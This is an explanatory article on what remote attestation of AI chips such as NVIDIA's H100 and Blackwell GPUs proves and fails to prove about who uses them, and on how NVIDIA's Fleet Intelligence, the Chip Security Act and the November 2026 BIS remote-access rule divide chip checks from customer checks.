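# What hardware attestation proves about who is using an AI chip

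## What an attestation report says, and what it omits about the user

In remote attestation, a device sends a signed report of its identity and configuration to a distant party that checks it. A company can use it to keep compromised laptops off its network, and a hospital can use it to check another machine before sending it patient records. More recently, chip makers have built it into AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large models. NVIDIA released the first commercial version for graphics processing units (GPUs) with its Hopper generation, as part of a set of protections called confidential computing, which hide a customer's code and data from the company that operates the machine.

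Suppose a company rents an NVIDIA H100 from a cloud provider. The company has the most reason to check that the chip is a genuine H100 in the expected configuration, since it is about to load a valuable model onto hardware it has never seen. A regulator has reason to ask who is using the chip, because US policy on remote access to AI chips depends on who the customer is. Attestation provides detailed information about the chip but almost none about the user, because a GPU cannot observe who pays for it or who started its workload.

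### The parties to an attestation

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9334. The device being examined is the attester. It produces evidence, which is a set of claims about itself with the signatures and certificates that back them. A verifier checks the evidence against expected values and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to release a decryption key or admit a machine to a network. The manufacturer is usually both the endorser, which vouches that the device can produce and sign evidence securely, and the reference value provider, which publishes the measurements a healthy device should show.

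In the rental, the attester is the H100 together with the virtual machine that drives it. NVIDIA runs an online verifier, and the tenant can also run one locally. The tenant is normally the relying party, though a regulator or a chip supplier could be one too. Such an outsider can get a result in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and presents it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier it trusts.

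This scheme has no role for the person using the device, and Birkholz and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on a manufacturer's endorsement. In their example, a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network wants to admit the ones it owns, not every healthy laptop of a given make. An endorsement helps to authenticate what a laptop reports about itself, but the decision to grant access may need something more specific, such as a public key for that device or for a user on it. Similarly, in the rental, proof that an H100 is genuine does not show that this tenant may use it.

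In the draft *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*, Mihalcea (2026) makes a similar distinction for encrypted internet connections. Certificates establish the other machine's identity, while attestation establishes what the machine is and what state it is in. Mihalcea wants attestation to complement authentication rather than replace it. But even the identity in a certificate is a network identifier, such as a hostname, which identifies a server and not the customer using it.

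### How a GPU attests

NVIDIA leaves much of its GPU attestation process undocumented. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed it on an H100 server by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools and extracting the reports and certificates that passed through them.

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different private key, called the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each GPU's silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards. Anyone with the matching public key can check signatures made with the private key, but nobody without the private key can produce them. NVIDIA also issues a Device Identity Certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to an authentic NVIDIA GPU. According to NVIDIA's patents, an internal processor called SEC2 does the attestation work, but according to a 2023 conference talk, a different internal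 processor does it. Gu and colleagues see no difference for security because both processors sit inside the GPU's protected boundary.

When the GPU starts, unalterable boot code loads the first piece of firmware and authenticates it. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive another key pair, the Attestation Key. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the underlying data changes, so a GPU running different firmware would derive a different Attestation Key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the Attestation Key, and the Attestation Key signs the reports.

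An attestation request begins with a nonce, a fresh value that the verifier's side generates and sends to the GPU, according to a developer's outline on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* *Attest GPU V3*, the reference page for NVIDIA's online verifier, specifies a random string of 64 hexadecimal characters, or 32 bytes. The GPU returns the nonce inside the signed report. A match shows that the GPU signed the report after the nonce was generated, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The nonce dates the report only roughly, because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a device may have collected some of the values long before it signed them.

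The verifier gathers a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the Attestation Certificate and the Device Identity Certificate, and the driver supplies the three above them, which belong to NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It checks the signatures up to the root and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

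The verifier then checks the report's signature with the Attestation Certificate and reads the report's 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. The verifier uses those version numbers to fetch the matching reference files from NVIDIA, checks the files' signatures, and compares each hash in the report with the allowed values. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. If every check succeeds, the tenant can switch the GPU into its ready state and start work.

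### How a confidential virtual machine attests

The H100 takes its instructions from a virtual machine, a computer defined in software that may share a physical server with many others. A program called the hypervisor manages these virtual machines, and on an ordinary cloud server it can read anything in their memory. A confidential virtual machine prevents this by having the processor encrypt its memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. AMD's version of this technology is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

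In SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the AMD chip measures the virtual machine while the hypervisor loads it (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). The security processor folds the hash, address and type of each page of initial memory into a running digest, so changing the contents or the loading order changes the final value. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the startup firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, the initial file system in memory, and the starting state of the CPU. It leaves out anything the machine later loads from disk or downloads. Two tenants who boot the same image and then train different models would therefore have the same measurement.

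The running machine can request a report of about one kilobyte from the security processor. Besides the launch measurement, the report contains the policy under which the machine started (including whether debugging was allowed), the firmware versions and an identifier for the physical chip. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets in the chip's fuses and from the firmware versions. A certificate chain links that key to AMD's root. For cloud providers that would rather not reveal which chip a tenant is on, AMD offers an alternative signing key whose certificate omits the chip identifier. A report signed with this key still proves that the hardware is AMD's, but a relying party can't use it to tell one processor from another.

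The security processor gathers most of these values itself, but the 64 bytes in the REPORT_DATA field come from the guest, the software inside the virtual machine. The security processor signs them with the rest of the report without interpreting them. A guest can put a verifier's nonce there, the hash of a longer document, or the hash of a public key, which lets a tenant tie its own key to the evidence. The verifier has to know what value to expect. Asad and colleagues warn that a report with a valid signature and the wrong REPORT_DATA may be a replay or a misdirection.

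The report also has a field called HOST_DATA, which the hypervisor fills in. The field is 32 bytes long according to Debian's *abi.go*, a source file that lists the report's field sizes. A provider could write a customer number into it. AMD's signature would then show that the host had supplied that number, but readers would still have to trust the provider that it was correct.

SEV-SNP also has a feature that comes close to showing who is behind a workload. Before launch, the owner of a virtual machine image can sign a statement of the expected measurement and policy. The security processor completes the launch only if the machine matches the statement, and later reports then include a hash of the owner's key. A verifier can accept any machine authorized with a key on its list. Such a report shows that the holder of a particular key approved the launch, but someone still has to establish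 whose key it is.

Checking an SEV-SNP report is much like checking a GPU report. The verifier fetches AMD's certificates, compares the root with a copy it already holds, looks for revocations and checks the signature. It then has to compare the contents with what it expected, because the signature alone proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. Asad and colleagues note that the evidence does not show that the software is free of flaws, and that a measurement taken at launch does not show whether an intruder took over the machine later.

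### Why one workload needs both sets of evidence

A relying party that received only the GPU's report would know that an authentic H100 was running approved firmware, but would know nothing about the software that sends the GPU its work. Intel (2026) states in the documentation for its Trust Authority verification service that a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment and depends on a confidential virtual machine to establish trust in it. The tenant's code and data are in the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, and the virtual machine can fully configure the GPU, so whoever controls the virtual machine also controls the GPU. With only the virtual machine's report, the relying party could not tell whether the workload was using one H100, eight, or none.

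The connection between the processor and the GPU also needs protection. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host and can watch the traffic between them, detach a GPU, or reassign it from one virtual machine to another. The GPU and the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine negotiate a shared secret and derive keys from it to encrypt the traffic.

In Intel's service, client software gathers evidence from the virtual machine and up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the evidence from its own processor, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verifier, and includes NVIDIA's result in a single signed result. The tenant therefore relies on both companies' verifiers. If NVIDIA's is unavailable, Intel issues no result unless the service uses a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier. Formats are still being settled, and *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions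 (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a common layout for results that cover an Intel confidential virtual machine and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Valid reports on the chip and the virtual machine do not by themselves prove that the two are working together. For devices made of several attesters, Birkholz and colleagues describe a lead attester that collects evidence from the others and reports the layout of the whole device. In the rental, software in the virtual machine does that job by asking the GPU for its evidence and opening the encrypted session. A relying party can have confidence in the pairing if that software was part of the measured image, but the launch measurement does not cover software that the virtual machine loaded after booting.

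### The fields of one GPU report

A relying party usually reads the verifier's result rather than the 64 raw records. NVIDIA issues this result as one overall token plus a separate token for each device. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything these tokens can contain. Version 3.0 has 31 claims for each GPU, some copied from the evidence and others recording the outcome of a check.

| Claims for each GPU | What they establish |
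|---|---|
| Hardware model (`hwmodel`), device identifier (`ueid`), firmware manufacturer (`oemid`), architecture check | What kind of GPU produced the evidence, and which individual unit |
| Certificate chain, firmware match with the certificate, report parsed, report signature, revocation warning | A key that NVIDIA certified signed the report, and the certificate fits the firmware described |
| Nonce (`eat_nonce`) and nonce match | The GPU signed after receiving this particular value |
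| Driver version, VBIOS version | Which releases the GPU is running |
| Thirteen checks on the driver and VBIOS reference files | The verifier found the right files, their signatures and certificates hold, and the two files do not conflict |
| Measurement result (`measres`) | The GPU's measurements match the reference values |
| Secure boot (`secboot`) and debug status (`dbgstat`) | Whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging facilities are off |
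| Issuer (`iss`) | Which service issued the result |
| Switch identifiers (optional) | Which data interfaces connect the GPU to NVSwitch chips |

Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two GPUs of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. Both entries list the model as GB100, the driver as 590.48.01 and the measurement result as "success", with secure boot on and debugging disabled. They share a nonce because both come from the same request, but their `ueid` values differ. Both also pass the architecture check, although NVIDIA's page still describes that check as covering only the Ampere and Hopper generations. The certificates for the reference files expire late in 2027, while the GPU's own certificate chain expires on the last day of 9999. For practical purposes, the chip keeps the same identity for as long as it works, regardless of who rents it.

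None of the 31 claims identifies a customer. The overall token adds six more: a version, an issuer, an overall pass or fail, a subject, the nonce and a set of digests for the device tokens. NVIDIA defines the subject, `sub`, only as the "subject of the claims", and the claims are about GPUs. If one tenant gave up the H100 and another took it over with the same firmware and driver, their results would show the same device and configuration. The nonces would differ, but a random nonce contains no information about who sent it. The claims also describe a device, which a provider may have partitioned among several tenants.

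Attestation can involve the user more directly in other settings. Birkholz and colleagues include the FIDO login standard among their use cases. In FIDO, the user's own device checks a fingerprint or a PIN, and attestation shows the website that this device is trustworthy. A GPU in a data center has no such contact with the user, since it receives only the software that the virtual machine sends to it.

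The device identifier can still help someone find the user. Given a `ueid` and a time, a provider with good allocation records can look up which account had that GPU. The name then comes from the provider's records, so a relying party that wants to depend on it has to ask how the provider keeps those records and whether anyone else can check them.

### The chain from chip to end user

Linking a chip to the party that benefits from its computation requires establishing several separate facts, and a different party can vouch for each.

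| Step in the chain | What needs establishing | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The accelerator is genuine and of the stated model | The chip maker, through the device certificate |
| Chip to host or virtual machine | This accelerator serves this machine | The processor maker for the virtual machine; measured software inside it for the attached GPU; the provider or server builder for the physical server |
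| Virtual machine to workload | The machine is running this software | The processor maker for the launch measurement; the software's publisher for what that measurement stands for |
| Workload to key | The workload names this public key as its own or its tenant's | The software in the virtual machine, through the guest data field |
| Key to account | The key belongs to this customer account | The provider, which registered the key |
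| Account to credential holder | This person or program logged in | The provider's login records; the customer's own administrators |
| Credential holder to legal customer | The person acts for this company | The customer; the provider, if it has checked legal identity |
| Legal customer to end user | The computation is for this party | The customer, or an auditor with access to its records |

Hardware signatures provide most of the evidence for the first four rows, but even there they need to be supplemented. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for documenting a deployment, makes the server's manufacturer or integrator responsible for evidence about the physical server. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry standards body, suggests that customers check hardware serial numbers to confirm that the machine they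 were promised is the one running their workload. That check depends on the cloud operator having reported the right machine. Similarly, a software measurement is a hash, which is meaningful only to a verifier who knows which program produces it.

Hardware attestation does not show which account is using a chip or who is behind that account. The provider decides which key goes with which account, and the hardware signatures would remain valid even if its database contained a false entry. A login record shows that someone presented a working password or access token, which may have been shared between colleagues or stolen. To link the login to a legal person, the provider needs know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the identity and ownership checks that banks also perform. A customer who has passed these checks is called a verified customer.

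The end user may be someone other than the customer. A verified customer can rent the H100 and run a training job for another company, and the evidence, the account and the identity check would all still be accurate. The provider would see only ordinary use by its customer. Unless the customer discloses the arrangement, an outsider would need contracts, payment records or messages to discover it.

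The links that rest on hardware all assume that the chip's signing key is secret. Birkholz and colleagues call keeping this key confidential vital, because anyone who obtained it could forge evidence. They add that in many cases the device's user or owner must not be able to extract it. This matters for regulated chips, whose owner may have a reason to forge evidence. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that published research has at times broken the secrecy assumption for some platforms. With a stolen signing key, a forger could invent the chip, the virtual machine, the workload and the key named in the evidence. The provider's identity check on its customer does not depend on the signing key and would still hold, but nobody could be sure which hardware that customer was using.

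## The case for checking chips and customers separately

Two sets of checks now cover a rented AI chip, and they are not cryptographically linked. The chip maker's tools show that the hardware is genuine and roughly where it is, while the cloud provider's know-your-customer (KYC) checks show who rents it. US export policy relies on both, and there are good reasons to keep them separate.

One reason to check chips and customers separately is that different parties hold the relevant knowledge. NVIDIA certified the key inside each GPU, so it can tell a real H100 from an imitation, but it has no contract with most of the companies that rent time on one. The provider does, and it can refuse service until a customer produces incorporation papers and a list of owners. Those owners can change quickly while the hardware stays the same. If a scheme wrote the customer's name into the chip's evidence,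 someone would have to correct it whenever the customer's ownership changed.

The two checks also deal with different kinds of evasion. An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) distinguishes Chinese companies that obtain smuggled chips from those that rent time on chips in another country. A location check can expose smuggling but not rental, because a rented chip never has to move. A restricted company that tries to rent can be caught by a customer check, though that check can't locate smuggled chips. A regulator can tighten either check without redesigning the other.

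Separate checks are also easier to run. A provider can ask who owns a customer regardless of which hardware the customer wants, including AMD's chips and NVIDIA's older ones. When the government changes its list of restricted countries, providers can change a form without anyone having to update firmware. NVIDIA, which runs its own cloud service, never needs to see another provider's customer list.

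### How Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU

NVIDIA's tool for the hardware side is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centers. NVIDIA presents it mainly as a way to keep large fleets of GPUs healthy and busy. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each GPU server. The agent reads power use, temperature, utilization and hardware errors, and sends these readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It does not change the server's settings, and NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that operators can see what it collects.

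The service also runs an attestation once a day, or whenever the operator asks. The agent sends the GPU's signed report to NVIDIA's online verifier, which returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence. The operator sees the result in an inventory of its GPUs, which it can download as a report to show an auditor.

Fleet Intelligence covers Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin hardware, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, a Hopper chip, can attest, but the service does not use that ability. For an H100 fleet, the service has only the readings that its agent takes from the server, and an operator who controls the server could in principle feed the agent false ones. NVIDIA does not say in its announcement whether a Blackwell GPU has to run in confidential-computing mode for the check to work. If it does, the check will not work for the many operators who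 leave that mode off.

Where attestation works, it helps inspectors detect fake servers. US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that smugglers had used replica servers to deceive inspections, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica may fool an inspector who only counts boxes, but it has no NVIDIA key and cannot sign an attestation report. An inspector who requested a report from every GPU on the inventory would find out which ones were missing or fake.

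### Estimating location from signal delay

Correct attestation does not show where a GPU is. NVIDIA's verifier issues no claims that give a location, and NVIDIA says that its GPUs contain no physical tracker. Fleet Intelligence has to estimate location from outside the chip. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, describes software that combines GPU readings with network delay. Exame, citing Reuters, reports that the time a chip took to communicate with NVIDIA's servers was enough to estimate which country it was in.

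The method depends on the speed of light. A server whose position is known sends a message to the chip and times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, and the chip spends *p* of them preparing its answer, then the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2,

where *v* is the speed of the signal. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of travel time allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance. (A cautious verifier would use 150 kilometers, because radio signals travel faster than light does in glass.)

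Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a GPU that should be just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and the signal's round trip takes 3 milliseconds. The GPU is then within 300 kilometers. If someone had smuggled it to the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometers away, the round trip would take about 20 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight fiber cable. The smuggled GPU's owner can delay a reply, which makes the GPU look farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the GPU is nearby, but a slow one proves little because distance, network congestion or an indirect cable route could cause it. A verifier can narrow the area further by using several servers in different places.

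The measurement locates the machine that answered, which may not be the GPU. If ordinary software on the server sends the reply, an operator could leave a cheap computer in the approved building and ship the GPUs elsewhere. To prevent this, the GPU itself would have to sign a fresh nonce within the timed exchange. The computer in the approved building would then have to forward the nonce to the distant GPU and wait for the signature, which would lengthen the measured time. The verifier would also need to know how long the GPU takes to sign, because each millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time adds 100 kilometers to the distance estimate.

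NVIDIA has not explained whether Fleet Intelligence works this way. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the company has not described how it will verify location during government audits. Without a signed and timed reply, the attestation is evidence that a genuine GPU answered, and the location estimate is separate evidence that some machine was close to a given server.

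### What NVIDIA requires of cloud providers

Operators used Fleet Intelligence by choice until November 2026. Early that month, Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA had made enrollment a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware explains that partners get NVIDIA's endorsement and preferred access to its chips.

On November 30, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. They will have to supply location information for their hardware for use in US government audits, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. NVIDIA said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet House committees examining whether the company had done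 enough to stop its chips from reaching China.

NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement and did not say which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses, as Infobae noted in *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). A requirement that included Hopper would cover chips that Fleet Intelligence cannot attest. It is also unclear how much NVIDIA itself will see. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware wrote that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

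NVIDIA will keep inspecting its hardware in person after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes these visits as a complement to the digital check and found no published penalties. Together, the visits and software could show fairly well where the chips are. But, as TecnoAndroid observes, knowing where an accelerator is does not establish who is using its computing power. NVIDIA's answer is to apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rule throughout its business, which means relying on providers to check their customers.

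### The Chip Security Act

Some members of Congress want to require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. The original text would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require a location-verification mechanism on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to promptly report to the department any credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in its license, had been tampered with, or had been diverted to a user other than the one named.

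The bill therefore treats location and users differently. A technical mechanism would verify a chip's location, but the exporter would have to report a change of user only if it happened to learn of one. The drafters evidently cared who ends up with a chip, but they relied on what companies learn in the course of business and did not require the chip to identify its user.

In mid-November 2026, the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that senators were still seeking tougher legislation. One proposal before them would have the Commerce Department track AI chips.

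Chip makers' public objections have mainly been about what such mechanisms could do to the hardware. In August 2025, when some commentators and policymakers were suggesting remote shut-off switches, NVIDIA replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The company argued that hackers could use any such feature to get into the chip. This is a serious objection to a hidden control built into silicon, but a much weaker one to checking location. An operator can see what the Fleet Intelligence agent collects and can remove the agent, and the agent cannot switch off the GPU. The objection also gives some support to checking chips and customers separately, since a customer check done by the provider adds nothing to the chip that an attacker could exploit.

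### How customer checks became part of export policy

The idea of applying banks' identity checks to computing predates the current rule. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power. The government would work with industry to set a threshold that exempted ordinary customers, and would adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim saw this as having an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing or cut it off at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip once it ships.

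In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along similar lines. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners, and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was based on two presidential orders, and President Trump revoked the more recent one in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

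The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), concluded in 2009 that selling computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS repeated this position in 2014. This left a gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could apparently still rent one in Malaysia. By February 2026, remote access had become a "path of least resistance" for restricted companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The institute warned that closing the gap would mean managing the use of computing over time as well as blocking individual shipments, and would require more know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

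BIS took a step toward separate checks in January 2026, when it set conditions for licensing certain chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the company receiving the chips must run rigorous KYC checks to stop unauthorized parties from using them remotely. The laboratory does not learn who the remote users will be, and its findings play no part in the KYC checks.

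### The remote-access rule of November 2026

An interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, made the broader change and took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

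A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, requires a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center if the exporter knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing to or for restricted companies. BIS will decide each application case by case, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as the good news for data centers in allied countries. Computing that runs only commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is excluded if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

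A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts, even if its Singapore office signs the contract, and a provider that checked only the subsidiary's registration papers would miss the restriction.

TPP is a measure of a chip's peak speed. BIS takes the number of multiply-accumulate operations that the chip can perform per second, in trillions, doubles it, and multiplies by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, a figure that already counts each multiply-accumulate as two. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question, so 757 H100s come to 11,984,824 and one more takes the total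 past the threshold. The National Law Review worked out the equivalent for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

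These are small numbers by the industry's standards. The 758 H100s would fit in 95 servers that together draw about one megawatt, while BIS guidance from May 2025 had focused exporters' attention on data centers above ten megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that the new rule formally rescinds, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP in a year without a license.

A customer with 758 H100s also could not train a leading model quickly. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the revoked 2023 order required developers to report their training runs. The TPP threshold will therefore catch many customers doing fairly ordinary work. TPP also measures speed, not total use, so the sum is the same whether a customer has the chips for a week or a year.

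BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so providers cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among them. It defines these as sites that use networks to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. For example, 400 H100s in Jakarta and 400 in Bangkok would together exceed the threshold if the provider ran them as one pool.

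Section 744.24 applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so by its terms it does not cover chips in a data center inside the United States, as the National Law Review points out. A Chinese company that rents from a facility in Ohio is therefore outside the new rule. The January 2024 proposal was mostly about data centers in the United States, but it never took effect.

### What suppliers have to find out

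Most of the rule's practical burden comes from the word "knowledge". In export law an exporter has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that something is true, and it cannot protect itself by declining to ask. In a note to Section 744.24, BIS says the exporter must obtain information about the data center's KYC checks and be able to give it to the government. Those checks must cover whether restricted persons own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. BIS included indirect ownership so that companies could not avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the note seems to extend the idea of an ultimate parent to companies that exercise control without owning a majority.

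A server maker in Taiwan that sells to a data center in Norway must therefore find out about the data center's customers and their owners, although it has no contract with any of them. If the data center refuses to answer or cannot, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use. The seller can rebut this presumption only by resolving the doubt before the sale. A supplier that gets no answer is unlikely to risk selling, so data centers have a strong commercial reason to cooperate.

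The duty continues after delivery. If a data center later starts providing restricted computing, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorization. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn their customers about this, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that were already serving restricted companies on this scale had until mid-February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license.

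Data center operators have duties of their own. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the license requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including a foreign operator that took no part in importing it. BIS also claims that a control in force since 2023 has always applied where a restricted company has remote use of more than half of a data center's total computing. It invites companies that violated this control to report themselves. The National Law Review finds BIS's reading surprising because the agency had never expressly said that the 2023 control covered computing sold as a service.

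Both thresholds depend on how much computing each customer gets. A KYC file can establish that a customer's parent company is in Shenzhen, but not whether the customer had 300 GPUs last month or 800. The law firms' summaries describe records of customers' ownership but mention no duty to record which chips a customer used. Suppliers that ship to US-headquartered companies in five countries with a high risk of diversion must send BIS monthly reports on the parties, product, quantity and date, but the National Law Review's list of what those reports contain doesn't include serial numbers. Linking a customer to a number of chips therefore requires the provider's own allocation records.

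### How both checks can pass

A hypothetical provider in Japan has 1,000 B200s. Fleet Intelligence can attest them because they are Blackwell GPUs, and every one passes. All the location estimates match the provider's address. One customer, a Japanese engineering company with no restricted owners, rents 400 of the GPUs. Another customer, headquartered in Shenzhen, rents 300. Those 300 GPUs total 10,800,000 TPP, so the provider needs no license to serve the Shenzhen customer. The provider has accurately disclosed both customers to its server supplier.

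Then the engineering company finishes a project early, and 100 of its GPUs go idle. The provider's scheduling software gives them to the Shenzhen company, which now has 400 GPUs and 14,400,000 TPP. This puts it over the threshold, but the checks give the same results as before. The GPUs are the same units in the same building with the same firmware, so they pass the next day's attestation too. The two customers are still who they claimed to be. Anyone who compared the hardware inventory with the customer files would conclude that the engineering company was still using all 400 of its GPUs.

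Nobody in this example has lied, and the provider may not have noticed, since clouds ordinarily fill idle machines this way. A dishonest provider could do the same deliberately and on a larger scale by recording a restricted company's jobs under the name of a customer that had already passed its checks. Fleet Intelligence would not catch this, because its agent collects data about machines, not about who submitted the work. A similar problem arises with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion. Huang's assurance that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of its GPUs could not establish who had been using them.

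### Whether business records already join the two

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that the provider's paperwork already links customers to chip use. Its contracts set how many GPUs each customer may use, and its invoices record how many each one did use. In the example, the Shenzhen company would have received a larger bill that month. An auditor who compared the bill with the contract would see the extra 100 GPUs immediately, without any cryptography.

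These allocation records are also hard to falsify for long, because a false set would have to satisfy everyone else who relies on them. A customer that pays by the GPU-hour will complain if it is billed for machines it never had. The provider's accountants need the invoices to match the money in the bank, and its lenders may want to know how much capacity it has sold.

The law gives providers another reason to keep accurate records. A willful violation of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Foreign operators, who may feel safe from American courts, still need new chips, and Legal 500 reports that BIS is considering further measures against companies that evade the rule, including adding them to the Entity List, which would restrict exports to them. In a letter to NVIDIA published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren cites Justice Department cases over $160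 million in H100 and H200 exports and attempted exports, and over $510 million in diverted servers.

Those cases are weaker support than they first appear. They are allegations about chips that physically moved, and they show that investigators can trace a shipment through customs forms and freight records, but a job that runs on the wrong customer's GPUs leaves records mostly in the provider's own systems. The sums involved also suggest that the threat of prosecution did not deter everyone.

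The government's power to punish misuse of remote access is also less certain. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule, because the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law. If a court found that BIS lacked authority for parts of the rule, providers would no longer face some of the liability that is supposed to keep them honest, but the hardware checks would still work.

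Business records are most reliable when the parties' interests conflict. The engineering company would object to paying for 100 GPUs that someone else was using, but it would have no reason to object if the provider quietly refunded the money. The Shenzhen company would not complain about getting more than its contract allowed. The presumption of knowledge has a similar limit, because it applies when a data center fails to answer. A false answer with plausible documents would not trigger it, and a supplier on another continent has few ways to detect one.

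An auditor could get further by using the two existing checks together. Fleet Intelligence keeps a history of how busy each GPU was. If the engineering company's records showed that its project ended on the third of the month, and the telemetry showed its GPUs running at full load until the thirtieth, the auditor would have good reason to ask whose jobs those were. This requires no new hardware and would probably expose a careless provider. But it works only if the engineering company kept its own records and is willing to share them. If the company took part in the arrangement, the auditor could tell that the GPUs were busy but would have only the provider's database as a record of who was using them.

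## Nonces tied to a customer account

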